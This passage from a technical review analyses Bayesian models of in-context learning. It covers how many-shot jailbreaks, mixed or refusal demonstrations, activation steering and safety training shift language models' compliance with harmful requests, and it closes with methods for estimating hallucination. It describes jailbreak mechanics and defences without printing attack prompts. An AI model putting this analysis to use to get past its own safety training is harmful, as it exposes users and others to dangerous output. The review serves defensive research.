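This departs from Bayes' rule. The probabilities $P_+$ and $P_-$ normally determine both the predictions and the speed of learning, but $K$ separates the two. It works like the exponent on the likelihood in Grether's model of non-Bayesian updating, and it also breaks the martingale property. For example, suppose that two tasks are equally probable and give heads with probabilities 0.9 and 0.3. After one imagined flip, the average posterior for the first task is still 0.50 under plain Bayes, but 0.49 with $K = 0.5$.

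The coefficient also makes the curve much harder to refute. With $K$ included, it becomes

$$P(\text{next} \mid n) = P_- + \frac{P_+ - P_-}{1 + \exp\!\left(-\ln\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} - Kn\ln\frac{P_+}{P_-}\right)}$$

This is an S-shaped logistic curve with a floor, a ceiling, a midpoint and a slope. Under plain Bayes, the floor and ceiling fix the slope. If a curve runs from 0.3 to 0.9, the ratio of its distance above the floor to its distance below the ceiling must triple with every demonstration. When $K$ is free, the formula can match any rising logistic curve between two probabilities, so a good fit to a single curve shows only that the curve is logistic. Arora and colleagues share some parameters across tasks when they fit several curves together, which partly restores the constraint.

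### How well the curve fits

Arora and colleagues first trained small transformers on GINC, the artificial dataset built from five hidden Markov models. They compared their law with three curves that have no Bayesian derivation. Two are power laws, one of them bounded at both ends, and the third is a logistic function of the logarithm of $n$. They then fitted all four to seven instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, on six datasets covering reasoning, personality and harmful requests. The errors below are root-mean-square errors divided by the average observed probability:

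| Curve | GINC, fitted to the whole curve | GINC, predicted from the first 5% | Seven real models, whole curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic in $\ln n$ | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |

The Bayesian law's one clear success is extrapolation on GINC, and it depends on how much of each curve the researchers fitted and how they simplified the law. When they fitted the first 10% of each curve instead of the first 5%, the ordinary power law had the lower average error. The original Bayesian law, with 31 parameters for GINC's five sources, fitted the whole curves slightly better than the simplified 16-parameter version, but its extrapolation error was 0.182, the worst of all. Much of the advantage may therefore come from having few parameters of the right kind.

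The fitted priors on GINC are better evidence. They were roughly uniform, like the proportions of the five sources in the training data, and the fitting procedure didn't force this match. The fitted efficiency also rose with the length of the demonstrations, as it should if longer ones convey more.

On the real models, most of the differences between the curves were not statistically significant. The averages also don't show how badly every curve did on the harmful requests, which came from HarmBench, a benchmark of requests that safety-trained models should refuse. The Bayesian law's error on these requests averaged 0.62 across the seven models and ranged from 0.19 to 1.21. Dividing by a low average probability inflates such figures, but the logistic curve's error also averaged 0.62, so the jailbreaking data give no reason to prefer the Bayesian law.

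Arora and colleagues accept that they cannot conclude the models are Bayesian learners, because non-Bayesian curves fit equally well. They fairly describe the models' behavior as compatible with a Bayesian interpretation. Of the four strengths of the claim, these results support at most a useful description, and on real models that description is no more accurate than its rivals.

### A lower prior or weaker evidence

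In many-shot jailbreaking, an attacker fills a long prompt with demonstrations of an assistant complying with harmful requests. In the Bayesian account, these demonstrations are evidence for a latent task in which the assistant complies. Safety training could protect a model by lowering the prior probability of that task or by weakening the evidence from each demonstration. *Belief Dynamics* and several other papers below use versions of the same formula, which adds the accumulated evidence to the log prior odds. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) applies it to models that handle images as well as text.

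A lower prior buys surprisingly little. If each demonstration triples the odds, a thousandfold cut in the prior odds adds only

$$\frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 3} \approx 6.3$$

demonstrations before even odds. A millionfold cut adds 12.6. The defender has to reduce the prior exponentially to make the attack longer by a fixed number of demonstrations.

Weakening the evidence each demonstration provides protects against jailbreaking far more than lowering the prior does. With a prior of 0.01, an attacker needs about 4 demonstrations if each triples the odds, but 48 if each multiplies them by 1.1. If each demonstration still tripled the odds, the defender would have to lower the prior odds to about one in $10^{23}$ to make the attacker need 48. If the demonstrations are equally probable under both tasks, no number of them will shift the posterior.

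A third possibility is to lower the ceiling, $P_+$. For example, if training has removed the knowledge a model needs to give a harmful answer, the model may be unable to comply even when it assigns probability 1 to the compliance task. Under the two-task formula, demonstrations cannot push the probability of a harmful answer above $P_+$, but the formula leaves out the possibility that they supply some of the missing knowledge.

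### What training changed in GINC and Llama

To find out which quantity training changes, Arora and colleagues trained their GINC transformers further to favour one of the five sources, then refitted the curves. A little supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of the desired output, mostly changed the priors. Past a certain amount, nearly all of the prior moved abruptly to the favoured source, and larger models needed more training before this happened. With enough fine-tuning, the models also became worse at predicting the other sources, so the training no longer changed only the priors.

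Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of outputs and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. On GINC, it lowered the probabilities the models gave to correct examples from every source, including the favoured source. This can happen because DPO's objective depends only on how probable the two outputs are relative to each other, so both probabilities can fall as long as the unwanted output's falls further.

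The claim that safety training only lowers a prior therefore holds for light supervised fine-tuning on GINC, but not for DPO. The estimates also become less reliable as training proceeds. The Bayesian law's average error rose from 0.028 before the extra training to 0.070 after supervised fine-tuning and 0.085 after DPO, and the other curves fit the data about as badly.

Arora and colleagues then compared Llama 3.1 8B Base, which has only been pretrained, with the Instruct version. Instruct had lower priors on the unsafe behaviours, but its posteriors still approached one as demonstrations accumulated. They conclude that instruction tuning merely modifies the prior and leaves task knowledge intact. Their other fitted parameters do not support the word "merely":

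| Dataset | Efficiency $K$, Base | Efficiency $K$, Instruct | Ceiling $P_+$, Base | Ceiling $P_+$, Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.61–0.62 | 0.99–1.00 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.53–0.62 | 0.98–1.00 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61–0.63 | 0.99–1.00 |

(The ranges cover answers that express a personality trait and answers that reject it.)

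On HarmBench, the ceiling fell by more than half and the efficiency more than doubled. On the personality tests, the efficiency fell by more than half and the ceilings rose. These changes are hard to interpret separately, because the slope of the curve depends on the product of the efficiency $K$ and $\ln(P_+/P_-)$. If tuning moves $P_+$ and $P_-$ further apart, $K$ has to fall to produce the same slope. If this is a reason to distrust the other parameters, it is also a reason to distrust the fitted prior.

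The low values of $K$ also matter for safety because a lower prior protects a model better when it learns inefficiently from its prompt. In the Instruct model, about 29 HarmBench demonstrations have the effect that one would have under plain Bayes. If one demonstration would triple the odds at full efficiency, a thousandfold cut in the prior would add about 180 demonstrations to the number needed for a jailbreak, instead of 6.3. This protection could shrink as models get better at using long prompts.

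The HarmBench measurement is also limited because Arora and colleagues recorded the probability of a fixed opening phrase that signals compliance, and did not judge whether the rest of the answer was harmful. A model can start by agreeing and then refuse or provide nothing useful.

### Mixtures of good and bad behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove a more general result of the same type. They write a model's distribution over text as a mixture of an ill-behaved component, with weight $\rho$, and a well-behaved one. Each sentence has a behaviour score between −1 and 1. If their assumptions hold, some prompt brings the model's average score to within $\epsilon$ of the ill-behaved component's level or lower, and its length in sentences need be no more than

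$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\rho} + \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \ln 4\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is a lower limit on how well each further sentence distinguishes the ill-behaved component from the well-behaved one, measured as a KL divergence. With $\beta$ at 1 nat and $\epsilon$ at 0.1, the formula gives 17.5 sentences if the ill-behaved component has a prior weight of one in a million, and 24.4 if it is one in a billion. As in the two-task curve, the number of sentences depends on the prior only through its logarithm and is inversely proportional to $\beta$.

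Any language model assigns probabilities to stretches of text, so anyone can split its distribution into two components whose weights then follow Bayes' rule exactly. The mixture by itself is therefore not an empirical claim, for the same reason that a free prior makes every model Bayesian. The assumptions about the components do the work. The ill-behaved one must have a weight above zero, it must score badly on average after every possible prompt, and it must remain distinguishable from the other component however long the text becomes. A component that turned harmless after certain prompts, or that came to resemble the other one, would fall outside the theorem. (Wolf and colleagues do allow distinguishability to fade slowly in an extension.)

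Further theorems, some of which need extra assumptions, cover common defences:

- With a fixed protective prompt at the start, the length of the misaligning prompt that the theorem guarantees grows in proportion to the length of the protective prompt.
- Choosing the best of $k$ sampled answers adds only $\ln k/\beta$ sentences. At 1 nat per sentence, choosing the best of 100 answers adds 4.6.
- In a conversation, the model's own refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so the attacker needs more text overall than in a single prompt.

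Wolf and colleagues could not extract the true components of a real model, so they used the chat version of Llama 2 13B as the well-behaved component and a copy fine-tuned towards bad behaviour as the other. For agreeableness, one of two traits they tested, $\beta$ was about 20 nats per sentence, and the fitted parameters implied that about three sentences would change the model's behaviour, which was close to what they observed. However, $\beta$ here measures the distance between a model and its fine-tuned copy, so it partly reflects how much the fine-tuning changed the model. Personality statements are also a milder test than requests for dangerous information.

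The estimated $\beta$ was five times smaller for the pretrained model than for the model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common method of safety training. Wolf and colleagues suggest that RLHF may lower the weight of bad behaviour but make that behaviour easier to distinguish. Suppose RLHF raises $\beta$ fivefold and lowers the weight from one in a thousand to one in a billion, which triples $\ln(1/\rho)$. The part of the required length that depends on the weight then falls by 40%, so a model that misbehaves far less often by default would be easier to misalign. Wolf and colleagues rightly leave this as a conjecture, because the evidence comes from fine-tuned stand-ins for both models.

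### Steering as a change of prior

Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a network's activations while it runs. Researchers often obtain the vector by averaging the activations on two contrasting sets of prompts and taking the difference. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that steering changes the prior while demonstrations supply evidence, so that the two add up in the log odds:

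$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = b + a\,m + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}$$

In this formula, $p$ is the probability of the demonstrated behaviour, $b$ is the log prior odds, $m$ is the strength of the steering and $N$ is the number of demonstrations. The constants $a$ and $\gamma$ convert steering and demonstrations into log odds.

They tested the formula on personality questions with up to 128 demonstrations. For steering strengths left out of the fit, its predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with Llama-3.1-8B's probabilities. It also predicted how many demonstrations would make the behaviour 50% likely, with correlations of 0.97 for Llama, 0.97 for Gemma-2-9B and 0.91 for Qwen-2.5-7B. This is a more demanding test than fitting a curve whose points are all known, because the same four constants must describe every combination of steering and demonstrations.

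The exponent $1-\alpha$ is another departure from plain Bayes. Independent, equally informative demonstrations would add evidence in proportion to $N$, but the fitted evidence grows more slowly. With $\gamma = 1$, a prior of 0.01 and no steering, cutting the prior odds a thousandfold adds about 7 to the number of demonstrations needed for even odds if evidence grows in proportion to $N$. If evidence grows with the square root of $N$, the same cut raises that number from 21 to 132. The claim that a lower prior gives little protection therefore depends on evidence growing in proportion to $N$, which does not seem to hold in real models.

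The additive pattern is weaker evidence for Bayesian inference than the correlations suggest, because any model whose log odds depend linearly on its activations would show it, provided that steering and demonstrations move the activations in the same direction. The sum also cannot be used to tell whether steering changed the prior or added evidence. Steering's effect does not depend on the demonstrations, so it is natural to call it a prior, but doing so yields no additional predictions. The formula also describes probabilities averaged over many prompts better than those for individual prompts. It fails when steering is very strong, because predictions then move towards chance even with long prompts.

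If the formula is right, steering against a harmful behaviour only delays it, like any other cut in its prior probability. Wolf and colleagues hoped that controlling a model while it runs, as steering does, might avoid the limits their theorems place on training and prompting, but this evidence suggests that moderate steering does not.

### When ordinary requests count as evidence

A prompt that mixes harmful and harmless demonstrations is a stricter test of the Bayesian account, because the harmless ones should be uninformative. Suppose the model infers whether its task is to comply with every request or only with harmless ones. A helpful answer to a harmless question is equally probable under both tasks, so adding such answers should not change how likely the model is to comply with a later harmful request.

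Dai and Patel ran this test in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*. They used 1,404 harmful requests from three benchmarks, each with two random draws of demonstrations. They held the number of harmful demonstrations fixed, varied the number of harmless ones and fitted a logistic regression. Its coefficients imply the following effects of a roughly tenfold increase in harmless demonstrations:

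| Model | Odds of complying with a harmful request, multiplied by |
|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.63 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.66 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.97 (not significant) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.08 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after supervised fine-tuning only | 1.24 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B after DPO | 0.97 (not significant) |

The finished OLMo model fits the simplest Bayesian prediction. The falls in Gemma and Llama do not, but a slightly more complex account could explain them. An ordinary request is more probable in a conversation with a normal user than in a collection of harmful requests, so each harmless demonstration is evidence against the harmful source. Dai and Patel offer a similar explanation, that harmless examples reinforce the model's persona as a harmless assistant.

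To explain a rise in compliance, the Bayesian account needs another likelihood, one in which any helpful answer is evidence for a general task of complying. Since a suitable likelihood can produce a fall, a rise or no change, none of these results confirms the account. It would gain support if likelihoods estimated from prompts with one mix of examples correctly predicted behaviour with another mix.

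In the OLMo comparison, harmless demonstrations made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests after supervised fine-tuning, but not after DPO. If DPO had only lowered the prior uniformly, the whole curve would have shifted, but the effect of each demonstration would have stayed the same. DPO therefore seems to have changed what the demonstrations convey, which agrees with Arora and colleagues' finding that DPO affects more than the prior. However, this is only one model, and its developers may have changed more than the training method between the two stages.

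Rearranging the same 32 harmless and 32 harmful demonstrations also changed the compliance rate, by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, but hardly at all in GPT-OSS. An exchangeable posterior cannot produce these differences, because it does not depend on the order of the demonstrations. The posterior-reweighting paper on multimodal models avoids the problem by letting the likelihood of each demonstration depend on the ones before it, but its theory then no longer predicts that order is irrelevant.

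Models also differed in which parts of a demonstration they copied. When every demonstrated answer began with the same neutral word, Llama began 87% of its refusals with that word. Gemma almost never copied a demonstrated opening when it refused. In Llama, the demonstrations evidently changed the expected format without changing the decision to refuse. A single latent task called "comply" is therefore too simple to describe even Llama, the model that the Bayesian papers study most.

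### Refusals as evidence

If harmful demonstrations are evidence for complying, demonstrated refusals should be evidence for refusing. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, combined three demonstrations with one of two defensive system prompts. One described the model's role as a safe assistant, and the other described its task as giving safe answers. The demonstrations were either ordinary exchanges or refusals of harmful requests. The table gives the change in the share of safe responses under attack, in percentage points. The first two columns of results come from averaging their figures for each model on the AdvBench benchmark:

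| Defensive prompt and demonstrations | All five models | Without the reasoning model | Average over four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role, ordinary exchanges | +0.1 | +1.4 | −0.6 |
| Role, refusals | −0.9 | +2.2 | −0.9 |
| Task, ordinary exchanges | −6.6 | −7.0 | −3.0 |
| Task, refusals | −8.7 | −6.9 | −4.0 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that demonstrations strengthen role prompts and weaken task prompts. The claim about role prompts is doubtful because their averages for those prompts leave out the reasoning model, which did much worse with demonstrations, while the averages for task prompts include it. Across all four benchmarks, every combination had a negative average.

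The result for refusals with a task prompt is the hardest to fit to the Bayesian account. Three refusals lowered the share of safe responses from 93.1% to 82.4% in Qwen3-8B and from 96.5% to 82.9% in the older Qwen-7B. Wang and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain why safety rises with role prompts, but they attribute the fall with task prompts to added text diluting the model's attention. Both prompts tell the model to refuse harmful requests, so it is unclear why the two results need different explanations. Bayesian inference could also explain the fall if the refusals suggest that only openly harmful requests should be refused, because the attacks in this experiment disguised their requests. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations, and its models are all small and mostly old.

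Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, obtained a much larger effect from a single refusal. They added it to prompts with 32 harmful demonstrations and varied its position. The results for Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench were as follows, with the success rates also converted into odds:

| Position of the refusal | Attack success | Odds of success divided by |
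|---|---|---|
| No refusal | 63.5% | – |
| Before the demonstrations | 58.0% | 1.3 |
| Among the demonstrations | 42.5% | 2.4 |
| After the final request | 4.2% | 40 |

An exchangeable Bayesian learner would give the same refusal equal weight wherever it appeared among the demonstrations, so the difference between the first two positions is evidence against that account. The last position is harder to interpret because the refusal comes after the request the model has to answer, which changes the refusal's relation to the request as well as its order. This placement might have led the model to treat the request as already settled. However, scores on ordinary benchmarks fell by less than one percentage point, so the model still answered harmless questions when the added refusal came after them.

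Chen and colleagues prefer a gradient-descent explanation, in which harmful demonstrations act like a temporary round of harmful fine-tuning. They show that a model's activations for a fixed harmful request drift steadily towards those for harmless requests as the number of demonstrations rises from 1 to 16. A gradual rise in log odds could produce the same drift, so the drift does not favour either account. Their main formula also averages the effect over the demonstrations, as a single gradient step on the average error would, so it does not explain why more demonstrations have a larger effect or why position matters. They describe a second version that processes tokens in sequence and so could depend on order, but they do not derive the measured differences from it.

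### Jailbreaks without demonstrations

Many jailbreaks contain no demonstrations. Wang and colleagues list several families, including requests to play a character, harmful requests in disguised or encoded form, and strings of characters found by automated search. One 7-billion-parameter model with no defensive prompt gave safe responses between 63% and 99% of the time, depending on which of six such attacks was used. The learning curve cannot predict these differences because it depends on the number of demonstrations, $n$, and these attacks have none.

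A request to play a character can still fit a Bayesian account, since the request is evidence about which persona should produce the answer. Wolf and colleagues have this type of attack in mind. A string found by automated search is harder to explain this way. Saying that it raised the posterior of the ill-behaved component only redescribes the attack's success, because nobody has an independent estimate of the string's likelihood. Encoded requests and requests in rarely used languages may succeed simply because safety training did not cover them, without the model inferring a latent task.

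Resistance to demonstrations is also a poor guide to resistance to other attacks. In the experiments by Chen and colleagues, 32 harmful demonstrations succeeded against GPT-4o on only 10.2% of HarmBench requests, while two multi-turn attacks succeeded on 46.0% and 89.3%. The Bayesian account could in principle cover these attacks, since each turn adds evidence. But the attacker also chooses each message in response to the last answer, and the learning curve does not model this.

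The Bayesian account also does not explain the effect of reasoning. Qwen3-8B gave safe responses to 75.6% of the attacks on AdvBench without reasoning and 52.0% with it. Reasoning adds the model's own text to the prompt, but in a Bayesian account this text should not carry new evidence about the user's request.

### What the account implies for defence

A test that sends harmful requests without demonstrations measures only the start of the curve. Two models may both refuse 99% of such requests and still differ greatly in how quickly demonstrations change their behaviour. Developers should measure compliance at several prompt lengths, before and after safety training, to see whether the curve has shifted, which suggests a lower prior, or flattened, which suggests weaker evidence. They should also test a fit on longer prompts than those used to produce it, because the Bayesian law has so far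 extrapolated better than other laws only on GINC, and only when fitted to very short initial stretches of the curve.

Training should aim to flatten the curve or lower its ceiling. One approach is to include long harmful contexts in the training data and reward the model for refusing anyway, so that it learns not to treat them as evidence of what it should do next. Dai and Patel suspect that GPT-OSS-20B was trained this way, since its compliance stayed low with up to 128 demonstrations, but they could not confirm it. Chen and colleagues tested two methods of fine-tuning on safety data, at least one of which uses conversations with several turns. In Llama-3.1-8B, these lowered the jailbreak success rate with 32 demonstrations from 63.5% to 28.0% and 25.0%. The more effective method also raised refusals of harmless requests on the XSTest benchmark from 9.0% to 28.0%. Adding a refusal after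 the request raised them only from 9.0% to 9.2%.

Limits on prompt length help most when each demonstration conveys little, because an attack then needs more demonstrations. A limit might stop an attack that needs 132 demonstrations, but no practical limit will stop one that needs four. The low efficiencies and slowly growing evidence in the fits suggest that length limits could help with current models of moderate size. However, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues found that the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 adopted the demonstrated personas after a few examples, much faster than the smaller models, so a limit that protects one model may not protect a larger one.

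Some defences do not depend on the model's posterior. A separate filter such as Llama Guard, which Wang and colleagues mention as an alternative to defensive prompts, can classify the finished answer without taking the demonstrations as input. The filter will make some mistakes, but adding demonstrations to the prompt does not give it more evidence in favour of a harmful answer.

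## How to estimate hallucination from an implied posterior

Jailbreaking with demonstrations works by concentrating a model's posterior on a task that its developers wanted to rule out. When the posterior is instead spread over several tasks, the model sometimes answers as if it were doing the wrong one. Jesson and colleagues use this idea to estimate how often a model will hallucinate on a given prompt, without knowing the correct answer. Their estimate covers only one of the three things that researchers in this area call hallucination.

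### Three meanings of the word

Hallucination usually means a plausible false statement. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, the model gave three different wrong dates.

Jesson and colleagues instead use "hallucination" to mean an answer that is unlikely under the latent task that the demonstrations define. In one of their examples, the prompt contains news stories labelled World, Sports, Business or Science, followed by a story about British canoeists. Six of Llama-2-7B's 24 sampled answers were wrong, including "Olympics" and "Athletics". These are reasonable descriptions of the story, but they count as hallucinations because the task does not use those labels. If every demonstration contained a false answer, however, another false answer would be likely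 under the task and would not count as a hallucination.

The third meaning of hallucination is the drift that Falck and colleagues found when a model conditions on its own output. This drift is a fault in a series of predictions, so a model can drift without producing a false statement. An exact Bayesian model with a bad prior would never drift but could still give wrong answers.

The Bayesian account addresses the second meaning directly, since the definition refers to latent tasks. It rules out the third instead of explaining it. It covers false statements only when they result from the model's posterior over tasks, so it leaves out many of the best-known cases.

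### The posterior hallucination rate

For a latent task $T$ and a question $x$, the likely set $A_T(x)$ is a set of answers whose total probability under the task is at least $1-\epsilon$. Any answer outside the set is a hallucination. If the task is a noisy straight line and $\epsilon$ is 0.05, the set could be the central range that holds 95% of the probability. For the integral of $x^2$ from −3 to 3, the set might include "18", "eighteen" and "9+9".

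The true hallucination rate is the probability that an answer sampled from the model falls outside the likely set of the right task. Nobody can compute it without knowing the right task, so Jesson and colleagues average over the tasks that remain possible, weighting each by its posterior. With a finite number of tasks, the posterior hallucination rate is

$$h_\epsilon(x) = \sum_{m} P(T_m \mid D)\; P\big(y \notin A_{T_m}(x) \mid x, D\big)$$

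Suppose that a prompt contains one demonstration, "2 -> 4", followed by "3 ->". The task could be doubling, which gives 6, or squaring, which gives 9. If the posterior is 0.8 for doubling and 0.2 for squaring, the model answers 6 with probability 0.8 and 9 with probability 0.2. When doubling is right, the true rate is 0.2. When squaring is right, it is 0.8. The posterior rate is

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

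This number is correct on average over many such prompts if doubling is the right task in 80% of them, but it is wrong for each individual prompt, where the true rate is either 0.2 or 0.8. It applies only to sampled answers. A model that always chose its most probable answer would output 6 every time and be wrong on 20% of these prompts.

If there are two tasks, and each gives a different answer with certainty, the posterior rate is $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the posterior probability of either task. This rate cannot exceed 0.5, however often the model is wrong.

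### Imagined examples in place of the task

A language model does not provide its posterior or its likelihoods. Jesson and colleagues get around this by letting the model extend the prompt with imagined examples, which narrow down the task much as real ones would. For one question, the procedure is:

1. Have the model generate a new input and answer, add them to the prompt, and repeat until the prompt contains the chosen number of imagined examples.

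2. Sample answers to the question from the extended prompt, record their log probabilities, and set a cutoff at the $\epsilon$ quantile. With $\epsilon = 0.05$, about 5% of these answers fall below it.

3. Sample answers to the same question from the original prompt, and calculate how probable each one is given the extended prompt. Any answer below the cutoff counts as a hallucination.

4. Repeat the whole process with new imagined examples, and average the share of hallucinations.

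In the example above, the model might generate "5 -> 10" in 80% of the repetitions and "5 -> 25" in the rest. After "5 -> 25", only squaring fits, so an answer of 6 sampled from the original prompt becomes very improbable and counts as a hallucination. Over many repetitions, the average approaches 0.32.

Jesson and colleagues list three approximations. They use the model's predictions in place of the true posterior predictive, a limited number of random samples in place of exact averages, and a short run of imagined examples in place of the infinite run that the theory requires. The last approximation can matter a lot. With no imagined examples and $\epsilon = 0.05$, the estimate for the doubling prompt would be zero, because 9 has a probability of 0.2, which is too high to fall below the cutoff.

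### Results on regression

Jesson and colleagues first tested the method on a problem where they could calculate the true hallucination rate. They trained a transformer on 8,000 random functions, each given as a list of noisy points, and tested it on 200 new functions. For each estimate, they ran 40 repetitions, each with 100 points generated by the model.

The estimated and true rates both fell as the prompt gained more points, and both dipped near inputs that the prompt covered. The estimates were close to the true rates when the prompt had few points, but they became less accurate and tended to be too low as it gained more. Changing the number of samples or imagined points did not remove this bias.

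They suggest that the transformer had not learned the right distribution exactly, and that the true rate is a different quantity from its posterior average. The second explanation cannot account for a bias that persists when they average over many functions. As the doubling example shows, a correct posterior rate matches the true rate on average, even though the two differ on individual prompts. The test functions came from the same distribution as the training functions, so a consistent shortfall suggests that the transformer's imagined points represent the wrong posterior.

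In another experiment, on straight lines and cubic curves, where an exact posterior is available, the transformer's estimates were close to the exact values. Jesson and colleagues take this as support for the second cause. However, these prompts had at most eight points, and the estimates in the first experiment were also good for short prompts.

### Results on text

The text experiments covered six tasks, with 2 to 32 demonstrations per prompt. Each estimate used ten repetitions, five imagined examples and 50 sampled answers. Since the true task is unknown, Jesson and colleagues compared their estimate with two substitutes for the true hallucination rate. These are the error rate and what they call the model hallucination rate, which is how often an answer becomes unlikely once the prompt includes many more real demonstrations.

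With $\epsilon = 0.05$, the estimate followed the model hallucination rate on all six tasks, including those that Llama-2-7B could barely do. This shows that imagined examples can predict how real ones would change the model's answers. It reveals little about whether those answers are correct, because the model's earlier predictions are judged against its own later ones.

To predict errors, they raised $\epsilon$ to 0.75. For a task with two labels, a cutoff of 0.05 counts a label as a hallucination only if the extended prompt gives it a probability below 5%. A cutoff of 0.75 counts every label except the most probable one. The results with the higher cutoff were:

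| Task | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | Follows the error rate | Follows |
| Subjective or objective sentences | Follows | Follows |
| News topics | Follows | Follows |
| Whether two medical questions mean the same | Does not follow | Follows |
| Whether one sentence implies another (RTE) | Does not follow | Follows |
| Whether a sentence with a replaced pronoun follows (WNLI) | Does not follow | Does not follow |

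Llama-2-7B did little better than guessing on the three tasks where the estimate failed. Jesson and colleagues explain that the method covers errors caused by too little context, not by a lack of ability. But the estimate worked for Gemma-2-9B on the medical questions, which surprised them because that model was also close to guessing. One possible reason is that a model that gives two labels equal probability will be wrong half the time, and its estimate will also be about one half. The estimate fails when a model is guessing but gives one label a clearly higher probability.

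They also varied the settings on the film reviews:

| Llama-2 model | Imagined examples | Repetitions | Sampled answers | Average gap from the error rate | Variance in the error rate explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.041 | 70% |
| 7B | 10 | 10 | 50 | 0.045 | 71% |
| 7B | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.042 | 76% |
| 7B | 10 | 20 | 100 | 0.044 | 72% |
| 13B | 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.041 | 67% |
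| 13B | 5 | 20 | 100 | 0.042 | 73% |

Taking more samples helped somewhat. Generating more examples should have helped too, since the theory requires infinitely many, but the average gap grew slightly. Errors that build up as the model conditions on its own output could explain this, although the differences are small and come from one task.

A simpler estimate might have done as well. When each possible task has only one answer, the posterior rate equals one minus the sum of the squared answer probabilities, which can be computed without imagined examples. For the doubling prompt, it is $1 - 0.8^2 - 0.2^2 = 0.32$. Imagined examples become useful when answers vary even if the task is known. For a coin known to be fair, the simple formula gives 0.5, although neither heads nor tails is a hallucination. With $\epsilon = 0.75$, the method mostly loses this advantage, because it treats every label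 but the top one as wrong. Its success at predicting errors may therefore show mainly that the models' token probabilities were good on those tasks, and is weak evidence that the imagined examples represent a posterior.

### What happens if the imagined data drift

The method relies on the coherence that Falck and colleagues found missing in several models. If the imagined examples favour some tasks more than the model's own predictions do, the average in step 4 uses the wrong weights. Suppose that the model still answers 6 with probability 0.8, but 95% of its extended prompts point to doubling. The estimate falls from 0.32 to

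$$0.95 \times 0.2 + 0.05 \times 0.8 = 0.23$$

If only half of them point to doubling, it rises to 0.50. Drift can therefore make a prompt look safer or riskier than it is, and a reader cannot tell which from the estimate alone.

The results on the easier text tasks support Jesson and colleagues' reply that estimates can be useful despite such failures. Five imagined examples also make a short continuation, and Falck and colleagues found coin predictions mostly coherent over short continuations. But the two groups tested different tasks, and neither measured both drift and the accuracy of these estimates on the same prompts. Doing so would show how much drift the method can tolerate.

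### Checking whether the model suits the task

The estimate assumes that the model's prior includes something close to the right task. In their later paper, on whether generative AI can solve a given in-context learning problem, Jesson and colleagues point out that every method based on a model's uncertainty needs such an assumption. They illustrate how the assumption can fail with a transformer trained only on straight lines. Given points from a curve, it makes wrong predictions with far too little uncertainty.

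Their check compares real examples with examples that the model generates. Let $g$ be the average log loss per token, computed with an extended prompt. Over $M$ repetitions, the check calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \mathbf{1}\big\{\, g_i(\text{generated examples}) \ge g_i(\text{real examples}) \,\big\}$$

If the generated examples are at least as surprising as the real ones in only one of 20 repetitions, $p$ is 0.05, a sign that the model may have the task wrong.

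The tests also covered numbers and images, besides text with Llama-2. With a transformer trained on one kind of random function, the check flagged functions of another kind. With one trained on photographs of house numbers, it flagged handwritten digits and photographs of objects. When the model predicted poorly for lack of data, the version with imagined examples tended to give lower values, but the simpler version did not. On Gemma-2-9B, however, the version with imagined examples raised many false alarms at every threshold, and only the simpler version clearly separated film reviews from medical questions.

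In the text experiments, the check may be detecting unfamiliar text rather than an inability to answer, because the log loss covers every token of an example, and a film review has many more tokens than its one-word label. One could separate these explanations by scoring only the answers, or by asking an easy and a hard question about the same inputs.

The check also needs real examples with known answers, which the posterior hallucination rate does not. Someone who has such examples could just measure the error rate. The check adds information when even a perfect predictor would often be wrong, because a high error rate then does not mean that the model has misunderstood the task. In the diagnosis task of Falck and colleagues, for example, the best guess fails 30% of the time.

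### Facts that demonstrations cannot supply

Kalai and colleagues explain false statements without referring to in-context learning. They compare generating text with a simpler problem, which is to classify statements as valid or false when half are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can act as a classifier by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. For a model without prompts, they prove that

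$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \times \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta$$

where $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and false statements. The last term, $\delta$, measures miscalibration: the difference between how often training text and the model's own output exceed the classifier's threshold. Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero, because a model with a large $\delta$ could lower its log loss by rescaling its probabilities.

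If the training data contain nothing about a person's birthday, a classifier cannot tell the true date from the 364 false ones. Its misclassification rate is close to one half, so the lower bound on the error rate is close to one. A base model, which has only been pretrained, must therefore invent birthdays or be badly calibrated. A model that always answers "I don't know" avoids errors but does not predict text well.

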